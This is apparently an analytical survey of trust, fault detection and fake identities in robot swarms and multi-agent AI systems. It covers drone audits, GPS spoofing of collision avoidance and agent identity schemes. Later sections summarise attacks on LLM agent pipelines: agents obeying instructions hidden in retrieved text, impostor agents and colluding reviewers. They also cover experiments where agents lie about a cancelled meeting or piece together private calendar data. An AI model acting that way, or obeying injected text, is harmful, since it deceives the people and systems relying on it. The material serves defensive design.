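A captured drone keeps its certificate, its transmitter and its body, so it passes every identity check. So does a robot whose owner has told it to cheat a partner firm, or one that sends false information only because its sensor is broken. Each counts as only one member of the team, but it can still hide a hazard, report one that does not exist or lead others off course. Its teammates can detect it only by comparing its reports and actions with their own observations.

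### Auditing a teammate's reports

Mahesh and colleagues simulated mapping drones that audit one another's map data. Each drone records which teammate reported each cell of its map, and checks the report if it later observes that cell itself.

An honest teammate's report can also produce a mismatch, because of sensor noise or the edge of a wall. The drone therefore counts a mismatch only if it has seen at least 70% of the surrounding area itself and neither it nor a teammate it already trusts has reported the same value within 40 cm. It then calculates the probability that more than 2% of the teammate's reports are wrong, and rejects the teammate if that probability exceeds 99%. Six wrong cells out of 100 are enough for rejection, as are about 55 out of 2,000. On the maps used to set the 2% limit, the worst honest drone had 0.04% of its cells wrong.

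Walls get a separate audit, because a few false wall cells can block a route while thousands of correct empty cells keep the overall error rate low. But a drone usually checks far fewer wall cells than empty ones, and this small sample caused one of the two wrongful rejections in the 2,350 missions. The honest drone had four mismatches among 45 wall cells, which gave a probability of about 99.8% under the formula that its error rate was above 2%. With three mismatches, the probability would have been 98.7% and the drone would have stayed. The formula treats mismatches as independent, although neighbouring cells of one wall can easily be wrong for the same reason. The other wrongful rejection came from a rule that links each body a drone sees to a single identity. The rule linked a body to the wrong identity in a crowded tunnel.

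Mahesh and colleagues did not test the audit on a compromised drone that sends false information under its own identity, or on honest drones with wrong position estimates. An honest drone whose position estimate had drifted by 60 cm would report every wall 60 cm from its true place and could fail the audit. The researchers plan to make the audit tolerate drift.

### Judging robots and reported objects together

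An audit takes time because the drone has to visit the place it is checking, but robots that watch the same area can compare their reports immediately. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proposes NeST-Bayes, a method that uses these comparisons to judge the robots and the objects they report at the same time.

Every robot in the simulations broadcasts its position and a list of the objects it sees. Attackers can leave real objects off the list or add invented ones. They share a set of invented objects, so several attackers can confirm the same nonexistent obstacle. More careful attackers also consider what their neighbours can see and have just reported, and choose lies that few neighbours would contradict.

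Suppose robots A and B report a forklift in an aisle, and robot C, which also faces the aisle, does not. Either C is hiding the forklift or A and B have invented it, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If four more robots confirm everything else that C reports and contradict A and B elsewhere, A and B probably invented the forklift.

NeST-Bayes does this in three steps.

1. For each robot, it lists four kinds of relation: the robot reports an object in its field of view, the robot fails to report an object that others place there, two robots report the same object, or one robot contradicts another.
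2. A neural network, trained on 10,000 simulated scenarios, passes this evidence back and forth between robots and objects and gives each a score from 0 to 1.
3. The method adds each score to a running record, which starts with one point for and one against. A score of 0.9 adds 0.9 points for and 0.1 against. Trust is the share of points in favour.

After ten steps at 0.9, a robot's trust is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. After ten steps at 0.2, it is 0.25. The method trusts a robot whose final value is at least 0.5.

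Wang, Hsu and colleagues compared the network with a simple counting rule that uses the same four relations but treats every agreement as a point for and every contradiction as a point against. Each row of the table gives averages over 100 scenarios.

| Setting | Honest share of the team | Honest share of the robots NeST-Bayes trusts | Honest robots NeST-Bayes distrusts | Honest robots the counting rule distrusts |
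|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers lie at random | 85.3% | 98.6% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Cautious attackers | 85.1% | 86.5% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Aggressive attackers | 85.1% | 98.8% | 6.2% | 20.1% |
| 40% to 50% attackers | 62.1% | 89.1% | 14.1% | 50.7% |
| Simulated warehouse, two of five robots attack | 60.0% | 92.5% | 8.0% | 38.7% |

The counting rule does badly because it records a contradiction against an honest robot every time a liar disagrees with it. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes an earlier method that used hand-written rules and quickly distrusted a robot that hid only two of its objects. In the comparison by Wang, Hsu and colleagues, MATE distrusted 16% to 20% of honest robots when there were few attackers and 41% when attackers made up nearly half the team.

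The robot check misses most cautious attackers. In a team of 100 with 15 such attackers, these averages imply that NeST-Bayes would flag about three attackers and six honest robots as untrustworthy, so most of the robots it flagged would be honest. If the 15 attackers were aggressive, it would flag about 14 of them and five honest robots.

The object check works much better. Against cautious attackers, it raised the share of accepted objects that really existed from 88.3% without any check to 97.0%. A team can therefore reject a doubtful object but still accept other reports from the robot that reported it, which does much less harm than losing the robot.

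NeST-Bayes also made false detections, discarding 5.6% of real objects in the test with cautious attackers and 15% in the warehouse. The warehouse contained 26 objects, including walking workers and boxes falling from shelves, so the robots discarded about four real objects per run. A robot should probably drive around an object it considers doubtful, even if it would not rely on that object for anything else.

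A robot that no neighbour can check keeps its starting trust value of 0.5, which just meets the threshold for being trusted. A liar alone in an aisle therefore goes undetected, but an honest robot working alone keeps its place in the team. Raising the threshold slightly above 0.5 would exclude both.

All these results come from simulations in which a central computer evaluates the robots. Wang, Hsu and colleagues assume that the robots report their own positions truthfully and that the system can usually detect when two robots refer to the same object.

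### Checking what a robot does

*HoLA Robots* (2023) considers a centrally planned team in which a compromised robot heads for a forbidden area while reporting that it is on course. The planner arranges the routes so that robots see one another at set times, and a missed sighting exposes the deviation. The planner also limits how much of the plan it announces in advance, which makes it harder for a compromised robot to predict when no other robot will see it.

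Wang, Yang and colleagues add active tests in their May 2026 proposal for drone swarms, which is motivated by the problem of drones captured after admission. The swarm's manager mixes small test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given spot, with a drone's real work, and measures how late the drone arrives and how far from the target it ends up. After each test, the manager uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the drone is an insider, meaning a hostile drone that has already joined. It then admits the drone, rejects it or refers it to its neighbours.

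Suppose 20% of drones are insiders, and that insiders arrive late in 50% of tests and honest drones in 10%. If test results are independent, the probability that a drone is an insider changes as follows.

| Test results | Chance that the drone is an insider | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One on time | 12% | Admit |
| One late | 56% | Refer to neighbours |
| One late, one on time | 41% | Refer to neighbours |
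| Two late | 86% | Reject |

The middle category reduces the time lost to errors because a second opinion takes less time than a wrong decision wastes. Suppose the swarm loses 20 minutes of work whenever it rejects an honest drone or admits an insider. Asking the neighbours takes one minute, and their verdict is right 90% of the time, so a referral uses 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 minutes on average. For the drone with one late arrival, immediate rejection would lose an average of 0.44 × 20, or about 9 minutes, and admission about 11.

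With these figures, referral loses the least time on average when the chance that the drone is an insider is between 15% and 85%, the thresholds used in the table. A manager that had to choose after one test would reject the 10% of honest drones that arrived late. With referral, the swarm rejects only 1% of honest drones at this stage. But if the neighbours were right only 60% of the time, a referral would lose 9 minutes on average and would be the best choice only between 45% and 55%.

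The neighbours judge a drone by their own past dealings with it. Good conduct earns trust that fades with time, and bad conduct brings an extra "betrayal penalty". This makes it harder for a drone to build up a good record and then exploit it in an attack, as it can under the accumulated-trust rule. However, one fault can also greatly reduce trust in an honest drone.

Wang, Yang and colleagues expect insiders to save energy for later attacks and so do worse in the tests. But an insider that spends the energy can fly well, and in their example half the insiders pass the first test. In their simulation of 500 drones, 20% of them insiders, the whole defence cost less than the alternatives they compared it with. They did not measure how many honest drones the tests rejected or how much energy the tests used.

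*Energy-Based Optimization of Physical-Layer Challenge-Response Authentication with Drones* (Ardizzon, Salvaterra and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula in which a drone in level flight consumes about 309 joules per second. A 100-metre test detour at 10 metres per second would therefore take ten seconds and use roughly 3,100 joules. One such test every two minutes would take up 8% of the drone's flying time. A manager can avoid most of this by choosing test positions on the drone's route to its tasks.

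Wang, Yang and colleagues say that a drone's energy use commonly grows with the square of its speed, so flying the same test twice as fast would take four times the energy. The formula from Ardizzon and colleagues counts only flying time, so by that formula the faster flight would use less energy. A designer would have to measure the energy use of the drones in question.

Some movement tests check only identity. *Challenge-Response to Authenticate Drone Communications* (Piana, Ardizzon and Tomasin, 2024) describes a test in which a receiver secretly sends a drone to random positions and checks whether its signal weakens as expected at each one. An impostor that does not know the positions has to guess. In simulation, the share of impostors that passed fell exponentially with the number of positions. After three positions, about one impostor in 1,000 passed and about one genuine drone in 1,000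 failed.

The simulated area was 420 metres square, so two random points are about 220 metres apart on average. Three flights of that length would take 66 seconds at 10 metres per second and use about 20,000 joules, although Piana and colleagues also show how to choose shorter routes without weakening the test. A captured drone always passes this test because it receives the secret positions and flies to them like any other genuine drone.

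### False positions and collision avoidance

Drones that avoid collisions by exchanging positions must act on a report within moments, so they have little time to collect evidence about the sender. A false position can come from a disloyal member, a forged Remote ID broadcast or an honest drone whose GPS receiver an attacker has deceived.

Yeke and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025) tested two collision-avoidance systems. ORCA calculates a new safe velocity at every step from the positions and velocities that the other robots report. GLAS uses a learned model for the same job. The researchers looked for five outcomes: a collision with another robot, a collision with an obstacle, a detour into an area the attacker chose, a standstill and a long delay. None occurred in ten runs without an attack. With five false messages per run, every attack succeeded in all ten runs except the forced detour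 on GLAS, which succeeded in nine.

ORCA was more fragile than GLAS. One false message was enough to cause each of the five outcomes, because ORCA can change a robot's velocity abruptly at every step. GLAS reacts more smoothly. One false message could still cause a collision, but the other three outcomes took at least three messages. In a test with three small real drones in a room 6 metres square, false positions from one drone made another take the longer way around an obstacle.

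Messages with random errors did much less harm. Five such messages caused a collision in 10% of runs and ten caused one in 20%, but they never forced a detour or a standstill. The samples were small, but the results suggest that an honest drone with occasional random errors is far less dangerous than a drone that chooses its errors.

Yeke and colleagues also tested whether a drone could detect the false data. Two standard detectors, which compare each GPS reading with the position expected from the drone's earlier movement, raised no alarm at their normal settings. The researchers then made the detectors more sensitive.

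| Detector | False readings caught | Harmless readings flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each reading separately | 47% | 20% | 24% |
| Adds up deviations over time | 89% | 19% | 39% |

These figures imply that about one in eight readings was false during the test. If only one in 100 were false, fewer than 5% of the better detector's alarms would be correct. A swarm that cut a link at every alarm would then mostly cut off honest drones.

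Yeke and colleagues propose changes to the drones' collision-avoidance systems. A drone can smooth incoming positions over time so that one message cannot change its course sharply. It can also plan further ahead while still updating its plan often. When no velocity is safe, the drones can follow fixed priorities about which one moves first. Developers can train learned systems on manipulated data. The study also recommends signing and encrypting messages, though signatures would stop only outsiders and not a disloyal member. It further recommends checking positions by multilateration, in which several receivers locate a signal's source by comparing when it reached them.

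Cutting the link to a drone that sends false positions is a particularly poor response, because the drone is still in the air and others can still collide with it. A drone that cannot rely on a neighbour's reported position needs a camera or another sensor to track that neighbour. Yeke and colleagues warn that attackers may also be able to deceive cameras.

### Honest faults that look like lies

Checks on behaviour produce false detections because honest robots also make false reports. Sensors are the most common cause. Suppose two honest robots watch the same ten objects and each misses any given object 5% of the time, the highest rate in the NeST-Bayes tests. The chance that their lists differ at any moment is

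1 − (0.95² + 0.05²)¹⁰ = 63%

A single disagreement therefore means almost nothing, and a check has to look at how often a robot disagrees and with whom.

Blocked views cause errors that last longer. If a shelf stands between a robot and a worker, the robot will leave the worker off its list for as long as neither moves, and a method that uses only distance and angle will count the omission as hiding an object. NeST-Bayes reduces the problem in the warehouse by using a map of the shelves, but that map would not show a pallet left in the aisle an hour earlier.

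A receiver can't tell a lost message from one that was never sent. If a drone flies at up to 10 metres per second and reports its position every half second, consecutive reports should be no more than 5 metres apart. If four reports are lost, the next can be up to 25 metres from the last one received, and a filter with a fixed 5-metre limit would reject it. If the drone numbers and timestamps its messages, the receiver can work out how much time has passed and adjust the limit.

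Ba, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* that a jamming drone can adjust its transmission power so that the damage it does to other drones' signals looks like ordinary fluctuation. They work out when signal quality differs between an honest drone and a jamming one. When it doesn't, further measurements of signal quality can't help the defender tell them apart.

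Honest drones can also pass on false information from other members. *Local Conformity-Based Evolutionary Game Modeling of UAV Swarm Under Byzantine Attack* (2026) models how legitimate drones, influenced by malicious neighbours, gradually start to send false reports even when their own measurements are correct. A check that examines only the reports would flag these drones along with the attackers. Requiring each drone to send its own measurement separately from the swarm's shared estimate would make it easier to tell the two groups apart.

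Francos and colleagues note that congestion, hardware faults and lost communication can produce the same outcomes in a taxi fleet as an attack. Mistaken accusations would break the guarantee of the blocklist described by Wardega and colleagues, who left this problem to future work.

A team can also choose not to distinguish faults from lies. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often impossible, because a robot with broken wheels looks like one that refuses to work, and a dirty sensor has the same effect as a deliberate lie. Their robots vote on facts about their surroundings and stake a fixed share of their reputation on each vote. Robots that vote against the majority lose their stake to it. The majority also receives new reputation points, so robots that stay silent hold a shrinking share of the total.

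With a stake of one third, an honest robot with a dirty camera would keep 30% of its points after three wrong votes. Its influence would fall while its reports were bad, but it would stay in the team and could earn the points back after someone cleaned the camera.

Pacheco and colleagues tested the system on 12 small robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark, in 200 trials totalling over 22 hours. Up to four of the robots attacked, and the team rejected all their false proposals. It also twice rejected reports that honest robots had sent because of poor colour readings. In longer simulated runs, always with four attackers, the time to reach agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 as the attackers lost influence. But the system can tolerate faults in at most a third of the team, so when attackers already make up that third, one honest fault at the wrong moment can change the result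 of a vote. In 5 of 400 runs the attackers ended up with more than 60% of all reputation.

The real robots had only temporary faults, because Pacheco and colleagues stopped a trial to repair any robot with a lasting fault. Some attackers stood in front of the landmark and blocked the other robots' view. These attackers started fewer false proposals than those that combined false reports with silence, and they lost reputation more slowly. An honest robot whose view is blocked cannot vote, so its share of reputation shrinks too.

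## Fake identities among software agents

The owner of a software agent can start a hundred copies of it within minutes, give each one a name and a key pair, and have them all vote, post reviews or apply for jobs. The copies have no bodies for teammates to see, whereas a robot that lies under its own name is still one visible robot.

### What changes when members are programs

An attacker can create a second software agent by copying a program, whereas getting a second identity past a radio check requires another transmitter in a different place. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity framework for agents and assumes that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. A copy uses computing power only while it works, so an attacker can keep thousands of idle identities and activate them for a vote.

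Software agents also give off no signal that others could compare. The nearest equivalent is the network address an agent connects from, which is poor evidence. Honest agents with different owners can look related because they often run in the same data centres, and an attacker can spread its copies over several providers to make them look unrelated. Douceur's puzzles don't help much either, because an attacker can rent extra processors for the few seconds that a test lasts.

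An agent's model does not identify its owner. The framework of Ramil and colleagues records a hash of each agent's model, but all agents that run the same release have the same hash. These agents may have different owners, and one owner can run several different models.

Shared models also make honest votes less reliable. If five voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But agents that use the same model will probably share many mistakes. If five such agents always answer alike on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right only 87% of the time. A detector that treated frequent agreement as a sign of a single hidden owner would also flag these honest agents.

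Who can prevent fake identities depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organisation runs every agent and can issue all the identities. In a federated system, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In an open environment, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents, so nobody can require them all to use the same identity scheme.

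### False agreement and inflated reputation

Many agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out parts of a job and combines the results. It may ask a reviewer and a critic to check an answer before accepting it. If one attacker controls both, the answer seems to have passed two independent checks. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, simulated attacks in which these two roles gave false plans and false verdicts. The orchestrator accepted the result without verifying it 79% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

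An orchestrator that knew who owned each agent could give each owner one vote. If ten agents belong to four owners, and one owner has seven of them, that owner would have 25% of the votes instead of 70%. The rule doesn't exclude anyone, but it needs reliable information about ownership.

Reputation systems have the same weakness because they count reviews. Suppose an agent has 20 honest reviews that average two stars out of five. If identities are free to create, its owner can raise the average to 4.5 at no cost by adding 100 five-star reviews from invented customers. An honest competitor with 20 reviews averaging four stars then looks worse.

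### Agents known only by their position

An attacker can also take the place of an existing agent. In many agent systems, a program passes each message to a fixed place in the workflow and treats whatever answers there as the right agent. Bappy and colleagues looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs from TRAIL, a collection in which people had labelled 836 errors. The runs came from agents answering questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, or fixing faults in real software for SWE-Bench, a programming test.

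The study, published in August 2026, found the weakness in 77 of the 147 runs (52.4%). It appeared in 26 of 31 runs on SWE-Bench (83.9%) and 51 of 116 on GAIA (44.0%). In 45 runs, an agent retried a failed tool request without checking that the same endpoint answered the second time.

Nobody was attacking these runs, so the figures measure how often an ordinary system would have failed to notice a substitution, not how often substitutions happen. The 83.9% from the SWE-Bench runs is also weak evidence about teams, because those runs used a single agent and there was no teammate to replace. The weakness there was in how the agent interacted with its tools, and the rate was probably higher because programming involves many failed commands and retries.

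All 147 runs received a perfect security score under TRAIL's rules, so a conventional review would have missed the openings for attackers. But a system that stopped at every unverified retry would have stopped 45 honest runs and caught no attackers. If each agent and tool signed its replies, the system could verify a retry and continue the run.

Bappy and colleagues also simulated attacks on a team of ten agents, using three models. Without an attack, the team solved 80% of its tasks. The table compares how often the researchers found each opening in the recorded runs with how often the matching attack succeeded in the simulation.

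| Opening | Recorded runs with the opening | Success of simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows instructions hidden in retrieved text | 69.4% | 61–72% |
| System accepts a result without cross-checking it | 53.1% | 79–83% |
| System treats an agent's position as its identity | 52.4% | 76–78% |
| Agent can abandon its plan early | 38.1% | 81–86% |

A substitution counted as successful if later agents accepted the impostor's message and passed it on. The reviewing agents filtered out some of the impostors' messages, so substitution reduced accuracy less than the other attacks did. But the team recovered from a successful substitution at most 22% of the time. The ranking of the attacks is doubtful because the paper describes hidden instructions as the most effective attack but reports the lowest success rates for them.

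A signature check at each position would stop an outsider from answering in an agent's place, but not an attacker who had taken over the genuine agent.

### Tying an agent to an operator's signature

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a website check which service sent an automated request. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the service signs each request with a private key and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own domain. The website can then check the signature instead of trusting the name in the request. Such checks matter because machines now send 57.4% of requests, by Rijo's figure.

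The protocol ties the request to an operator but doesn't limit how many agents the operator runs. A website can treat all requests signed by one operator as coming from one source. An attacker can get around this by buying more domains. At $10 a year per domain, appearing as 100 operators would cost $1,000 a year.

Counting by operator can also treat unrelated people as one. A hosting company may run agents for 10,000 customers and sign all their requests with its own key. A site that gave each operator one vote would give those customers one vote between them. If it blocked the operator because of one customer's behaviour, it would shut out the other 9,999.

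### Tying an agent to a verified person or company

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a four-step system that ties each agent to an owner who has passed an identity check.

1. An approved institution confirms that the owner is a real person. The owner then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, to register a user ID on a blockchain without publishing their name.
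2. The owner registers each agent under that user ID. The agent's identifier includes a hash of its program and another of its configuration.
3. Before a sensitive action, the agent compares a camera image of the person operating it with a stored face template.
4. The agent produces a proof that the face matched, that its configuration is the registered one and that it ran the registered program. Anyone dealing with the agent can check this proof.

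BAID lets one person register any number of agents, but each user ID has a public list of its agents, so others can see that fifty reviewers share an owner and count them as one. This works only if nobody can get several user IDs. Checking that the applicant is a real person isn't enough, because the same person could apply again through another institution. Limiting a company to one ID is harder still. In one of BAID's own examples, the user ID belongs to the sales division of a laptop retailer, and a company could create any number of divisions.

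The proofs take much longer to generate than to check. On an ordinary laptop, proving the face match took 15 seconds, proving the configuration took 31 seconds, and proving each further step of the agent's work took about 38 to 40 seconds. A three-step conversation would need almost three minutes of proving time. Checking the final proof took 93 milliseconds. These delays would be practical for an agent that makes one important purchase a day, but not for one that exchanges hundreds of short messages.

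Ramil and colleagues' framework, published in October 2026, combines a key pair, a hash of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour and a signed link to a human owner. One of its theorems, titled "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", proves only that an attacker cannot pass as an agent without that agent's private key. It does not cover an attacker who registers 1,000 agents of its own, since that attacker does not need to impersonate anyone. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the blockchain's registration fee to prevent mass registration.

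They call the fee prohibitive for attackers but give no price, and the claim conflicts with their own assumption that registering identities costs almost nothing. According to measurements by Lin and colleagues, registering one agent in BAID uses 507,763 units of gas, the measure by which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation. If a unit costs a billionth of an ether and an ether costs $3,000, registration costs roughly $1.50, and the 100 fake reviewers cost roughly $150. At 20 times the gas price, they would cost about $3,000. That might deter someone who wants to promote a cheap product, but probably not someone who hopes to manipulate a large market. Honest owners also pay this fee for every agent they register.

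A deposit would be fairer. If owners had to lock up $500 per agent, someone running 100 fakes would tie up $50,000 and lose the money if anyone proved abuse. An honest owner would get the $500 back. Small operators would still need the cash up front.

### Tying an agent to a registry

Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open registry that links an agent's name to an internet domain, a certificate and a public log of registrations. In its example, the agent payments.example.com proves that it holds the right key and that its registration is current. The owner of example.com could create any number of names under that domain, but anyone who knew this could treat them all as one owner's agents. The price of domains is again the only limit on how many separate identities someone can create.

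Large software companies also keep registries of their business customers' agents. Each company knows which customer pays for each agent, so it can set a quota or report how many agents share an owner. But an agent registered with one company generally has no identity in another's system. If an attacker spread agents across five companies' platforms, no single company would see them all.

A limit on agents per person can exclude many honest agents. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people. A limit of ten each would have allowed at most 170,000 agents and excluded at least 89% of the total, even if none had been used in an attack.

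### Tying an identity to people who know each other

SybilLimit, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed in 2008, needs no central authority. It assumes that an attacker can invent any number of accounts and link them to one another, but has trouble getting many honest people to link to them. The fakes therefore connect to the honest part of the network through only a few links. Each user sends out random routes that pass from friend to friend for a fixed number of steps. One user accepts another if their routes meet, which is likely if both are honest but unlikely if one is a fake, because few routes cross those links.

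Mittal, Papamanthou and Song (2012), in *Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems*, give the number of fakes that an attacker can get accepted:

fakes = links between attackers and honest people × route length

With ten such links and routes of 20 steps, the attacker can insert 200 fakes, however many it has invented. Routes of ten steps would halve this to 100, but shorter routes from honest people meet less often, especially where people form tight groups with few links between them. A designer who lengthens the routes to accept more honest users therefore also admits more fakes.

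Mittal and colleagues compared settings at which SybilLimit rejected 1% to 2% of honest users. In one of their two test networks, which had 43,953 Facebook users, that is about 440 to 880 people. They do not report who was rejected, but users with few friends in the rest of the network are the most likely.

SybilLimit also reveals who knows whom. Mittal and colleagues cite a study in which more than 52% of Facebook users hid their list of friends, so they replaced each friendship with a link to someone a few steps away, chosen by a short random walk. The false links created more connections between attackers and honest people, but they brought distant groups closer together, so the routes could be much shorter. If the attackers' links rose from 10 to 15 while the route length fell from 20 to 10, the number of possible fakes would fall from 200 to 150. The false links improved privacy and,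 in these tests, detection.

Agents have no social connections of their own, so a scheme like this would have to use their owners'. It would limit how many agents one owner could introduce, which signatures and verified identities do not do by themselves. However, the limit would be higher for owners with more connections, and it would fail if people readily accepted links from strangers.

### Where the standards stand

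The main agent protocols do not address most of this problem. A2A, a widely used protocol that Google introduced to let agents from different developers exchange messages, deals only with connectivity, according to *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Lin and colleagues also noted in late 2025 that the communication protocols lacked a common trusted layer for registering and finding agents.

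Standards groups are working on parts of such a layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic standards, discussed agents in several groups at its San Francisco meeting. One group works on OAuth, a common way for a user to give a program limited access to an account. Another deals with the identities of programs that run across several systems, and a further session covered how to trace what an agent did on someone's behalf. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that the problems are decades old and that agents mainly add speed and scale.

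Many other bodies, including the web standards organisation W3C and the OpenID Foundation, are working on standards for AI. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds that W3C and the IETF overlap less than their similar descriptions suggest. The specifications of the Agent Name Service are still drafts. In July 2026, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, joined a project to build a lasting identity layer for agents (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that safety controls depend on.

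The history of OpenID suggests that a good standard may not be enough. Introduced in 2005, OpenID let people use their own web address as their identity, without a gatekeeper. According to the OpenID Foundation's *How we got here*, almost nobody used it because typing an address to log in was too much trouble. Three or four companies now vouch for most consumer logins. If a few companies also come to vouch for agents, they could prevent many Sybil attacks because they see so many accounts. But if one of them wrongly closed an account, the owner's agents could lose access to every service that relied on that account.

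### Honest agents that fail the check

Each scheme tends to exclude different honest people.

| What the identity rests on | What limits one owner's identities | Honest members most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's signature | Price of domains | Hobbyists without a domain; customers of a host that others abuse |
| Verified person | One user ID per person, if the institutions can enforce it | People who need anonymity or lack accepted documents |
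| Paid registration | Fee or deposit | Owners of many small agents |
| Platform registry | The platform's quota | Agents from other platforms |
| Links between people | Links to honest people, times route length | People with few connections |

An undeclared agent is one that a user runs without telling the service. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, explains that some agents sign their requests while others work inside the user's ordinary browser. The service may then see only a logged-in customer. A strict rule on agents therefore affects those that declare themselves, and gives their owners a reason to stop declaring them.

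Suppose 1,000 declared agents visit a shop, 900 of them legitimate, and that 300 of the legitimate agents and 40 of the hostile ones carry a valid signature. If the shop refuses unsigned agents, it turns away 600 legitimate agents and 60 hostile ones. About 91% of its refusals are false detections, and the 40 signed attackers still get in. The rule makes sense only if one hostile visit does more than ten times as much harm as one lost customer. The same weighing of harms decides when a robot should cut a link.

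Privacy suffers even when a scheme hides the owner's name. BAID publishes which agents share a user ID, so anyone who discovers who owns one of them, perhaps from a delivery address, also learns about the owner's other agents. A person who uses one agent for shopping and another to ask about an illness may have good reasons to keep them apart. Avoiding the scheme makes that person look like an attacker to any service that requires it. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for.

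Checks on behaviour cause another kind of false detection. Ramil and colleagues compare an agent's behaviour with its usual record to detect when someone has secretly replaced its model. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alarm if the time changes by more than 45. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm, but a slower network could cause the same delay. A replacement model that added only 30 milliseconds would not trigger it.

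Ramil and colleagues suggest catching more replacements by tracking more kinds of behaviour or by tightening the limits, but either step causes more false alarms. If ten measurements vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations flags 2.7% of honest agents in each period, and a limit of two standard deviations flags 37%. With monthly checks at the three-standard-deviation limit, an honest agent would have a 28% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A supplier's update to its model could trigger alarms for thousands of honest agents on the same day.

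Honest agents can also behave strangely without any fault in the network. Chugh and colleagues had two honest agents arrange a meeting between a student and a professor. When both agents ran the model GPT-5.4 and kept a separate memory for each conversation, they exchanged an average of 162 messages, mostly because they kept thanking each other after they had agreed. A filter that limited the number of messages would have blocked them.

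Few studies measure how often false detections occur. The researchers chose the 1% to 2% figure for SybilLimit as a setting for comparison on a network of people. Lin and colleagues measured speed and fees but not how often the face check rejects the rightful owner. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their behaviour check can raise false alarms but do not estimate how many.

### What a known identity does not reveal

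Lin and colleagues argue for strict identity. Without a traceable owner, they say, people must either confirm every step an agent takes or accept the risk of abuse. A service that can trace an agent to someone who will answer for any damage can let the agent do more on its own. If each person gets only one identity, a verified owner also cannot return under a new name after misbehaving.

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an agent's identity is not enough to decide whether to let it in. An attacker can have a valid signature, and someone can hijack an honest owner's agent and use it to do harm.

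Experiments by Chugh and colleagues support this objection. They had agents schedule meetings for a professor and several students or teaching assistants, then replaced one honest agent with a faulty one. In one experiment, the faulty agent replied promptly but kept making excuses. Honest groups of three or five assistants booked their meeting in 60% to 90% of runs. With the stalling agent, groups that used only GPT-5.4 booked it in 0% and 10% of runs, and groups whose professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 booked it in 30% and 50%.

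In another experiment, one agent falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled. The lie worked in every run when all agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had refined their prompts on the GPT-5.4 teams, so the mixed teams are probably less safe than the comparison suggests. Signed messages would not have prevented either attack, because the faulty agents did not need false identities.

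Five agents with different names can also get information together that one could not easily get alone. When an adversary had several students' agents each ask about the professor's availability on one weekday, each request looked harmless, but the professor's agent revealed free times and named calendar events in every run. An ownership record would expose the pattern if all the agents had one owner, but not if they belonged to different people working together.

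Chugh and colleagues still want signed identities, but only as the lowest of five layers. The layers above are reliable group messaging, a personal filter for each agent, shared rules for each task and institutions that investigate misconduct afterwards. The institutions depend most on identity because they need to know whom to punish. But Ramil and colleagues note that proving who is liable does not force a pseudonymous owner to pay for damage beyond any money locked up in advance.

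### Limiting the action instead of the agent

Loosemore combines identity checks with limits that work even if the service cannot tell who or what is acting. The service first checks the operator's signature, if there is one, and whether the customer's permission covers the request. It then applies its own limits, such as capping spending and asking the customer again before doing anything unusual or irreversible. Afterwards it sends a receipt so the customer can challenge or undo the result.

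If a customer's account has a daily cap of €200 and a hijacked agent tries to make 30 payments of €100, the service allows only two. The same cap applies to signed agents, undeclared agents and people. The customer sees the receipts and may be able to reverse both payments.

A spending cap has to apply to the customer's account, not to each agent. If every agent could spend €100 of the customer's money, an attacker with 50 agent identities could spend €5,000. Similarly, a service that asks for confirmation only above a certain amount should add up related payments, or many small ones will go through without confirmation.

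These limits also make false detections less harmful. A service that suspects an honest agent can ask the agent's owner for confirmation instead of refusing the agent. If each confirmation takes the owner perhaps a minute and the service questions 5 out of 100 actions, the owner loses about five minutes. But owners who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

A delay gives the owner time to intervene. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, an agent may trade up to $50,000 for 30 days, and any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blockchain blocks, or about 13 minutes. A cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has less than nine minutes to notice the trade and respond. An owner who is asleep will miss the trade, and the delay also holds up every legitimate large trade by about 13 minutes.

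Limits on what each agent may do work much less well when the harm comes from many fake agents doing the same thing. Each of 100 false reviews may be allowed on its own, and a vote does not spend anyone's money. A marketplace can accept reviews only from agents that have bought something, but an owner whose agents buy from each other gets most of the money back. If 100 invented customers each buy a €20 item and the marketplace keeps 10%, the owner pays €200 for 100 good reviews. To prevent this, the marketplace needs to know which buyers and sellers share an owner.
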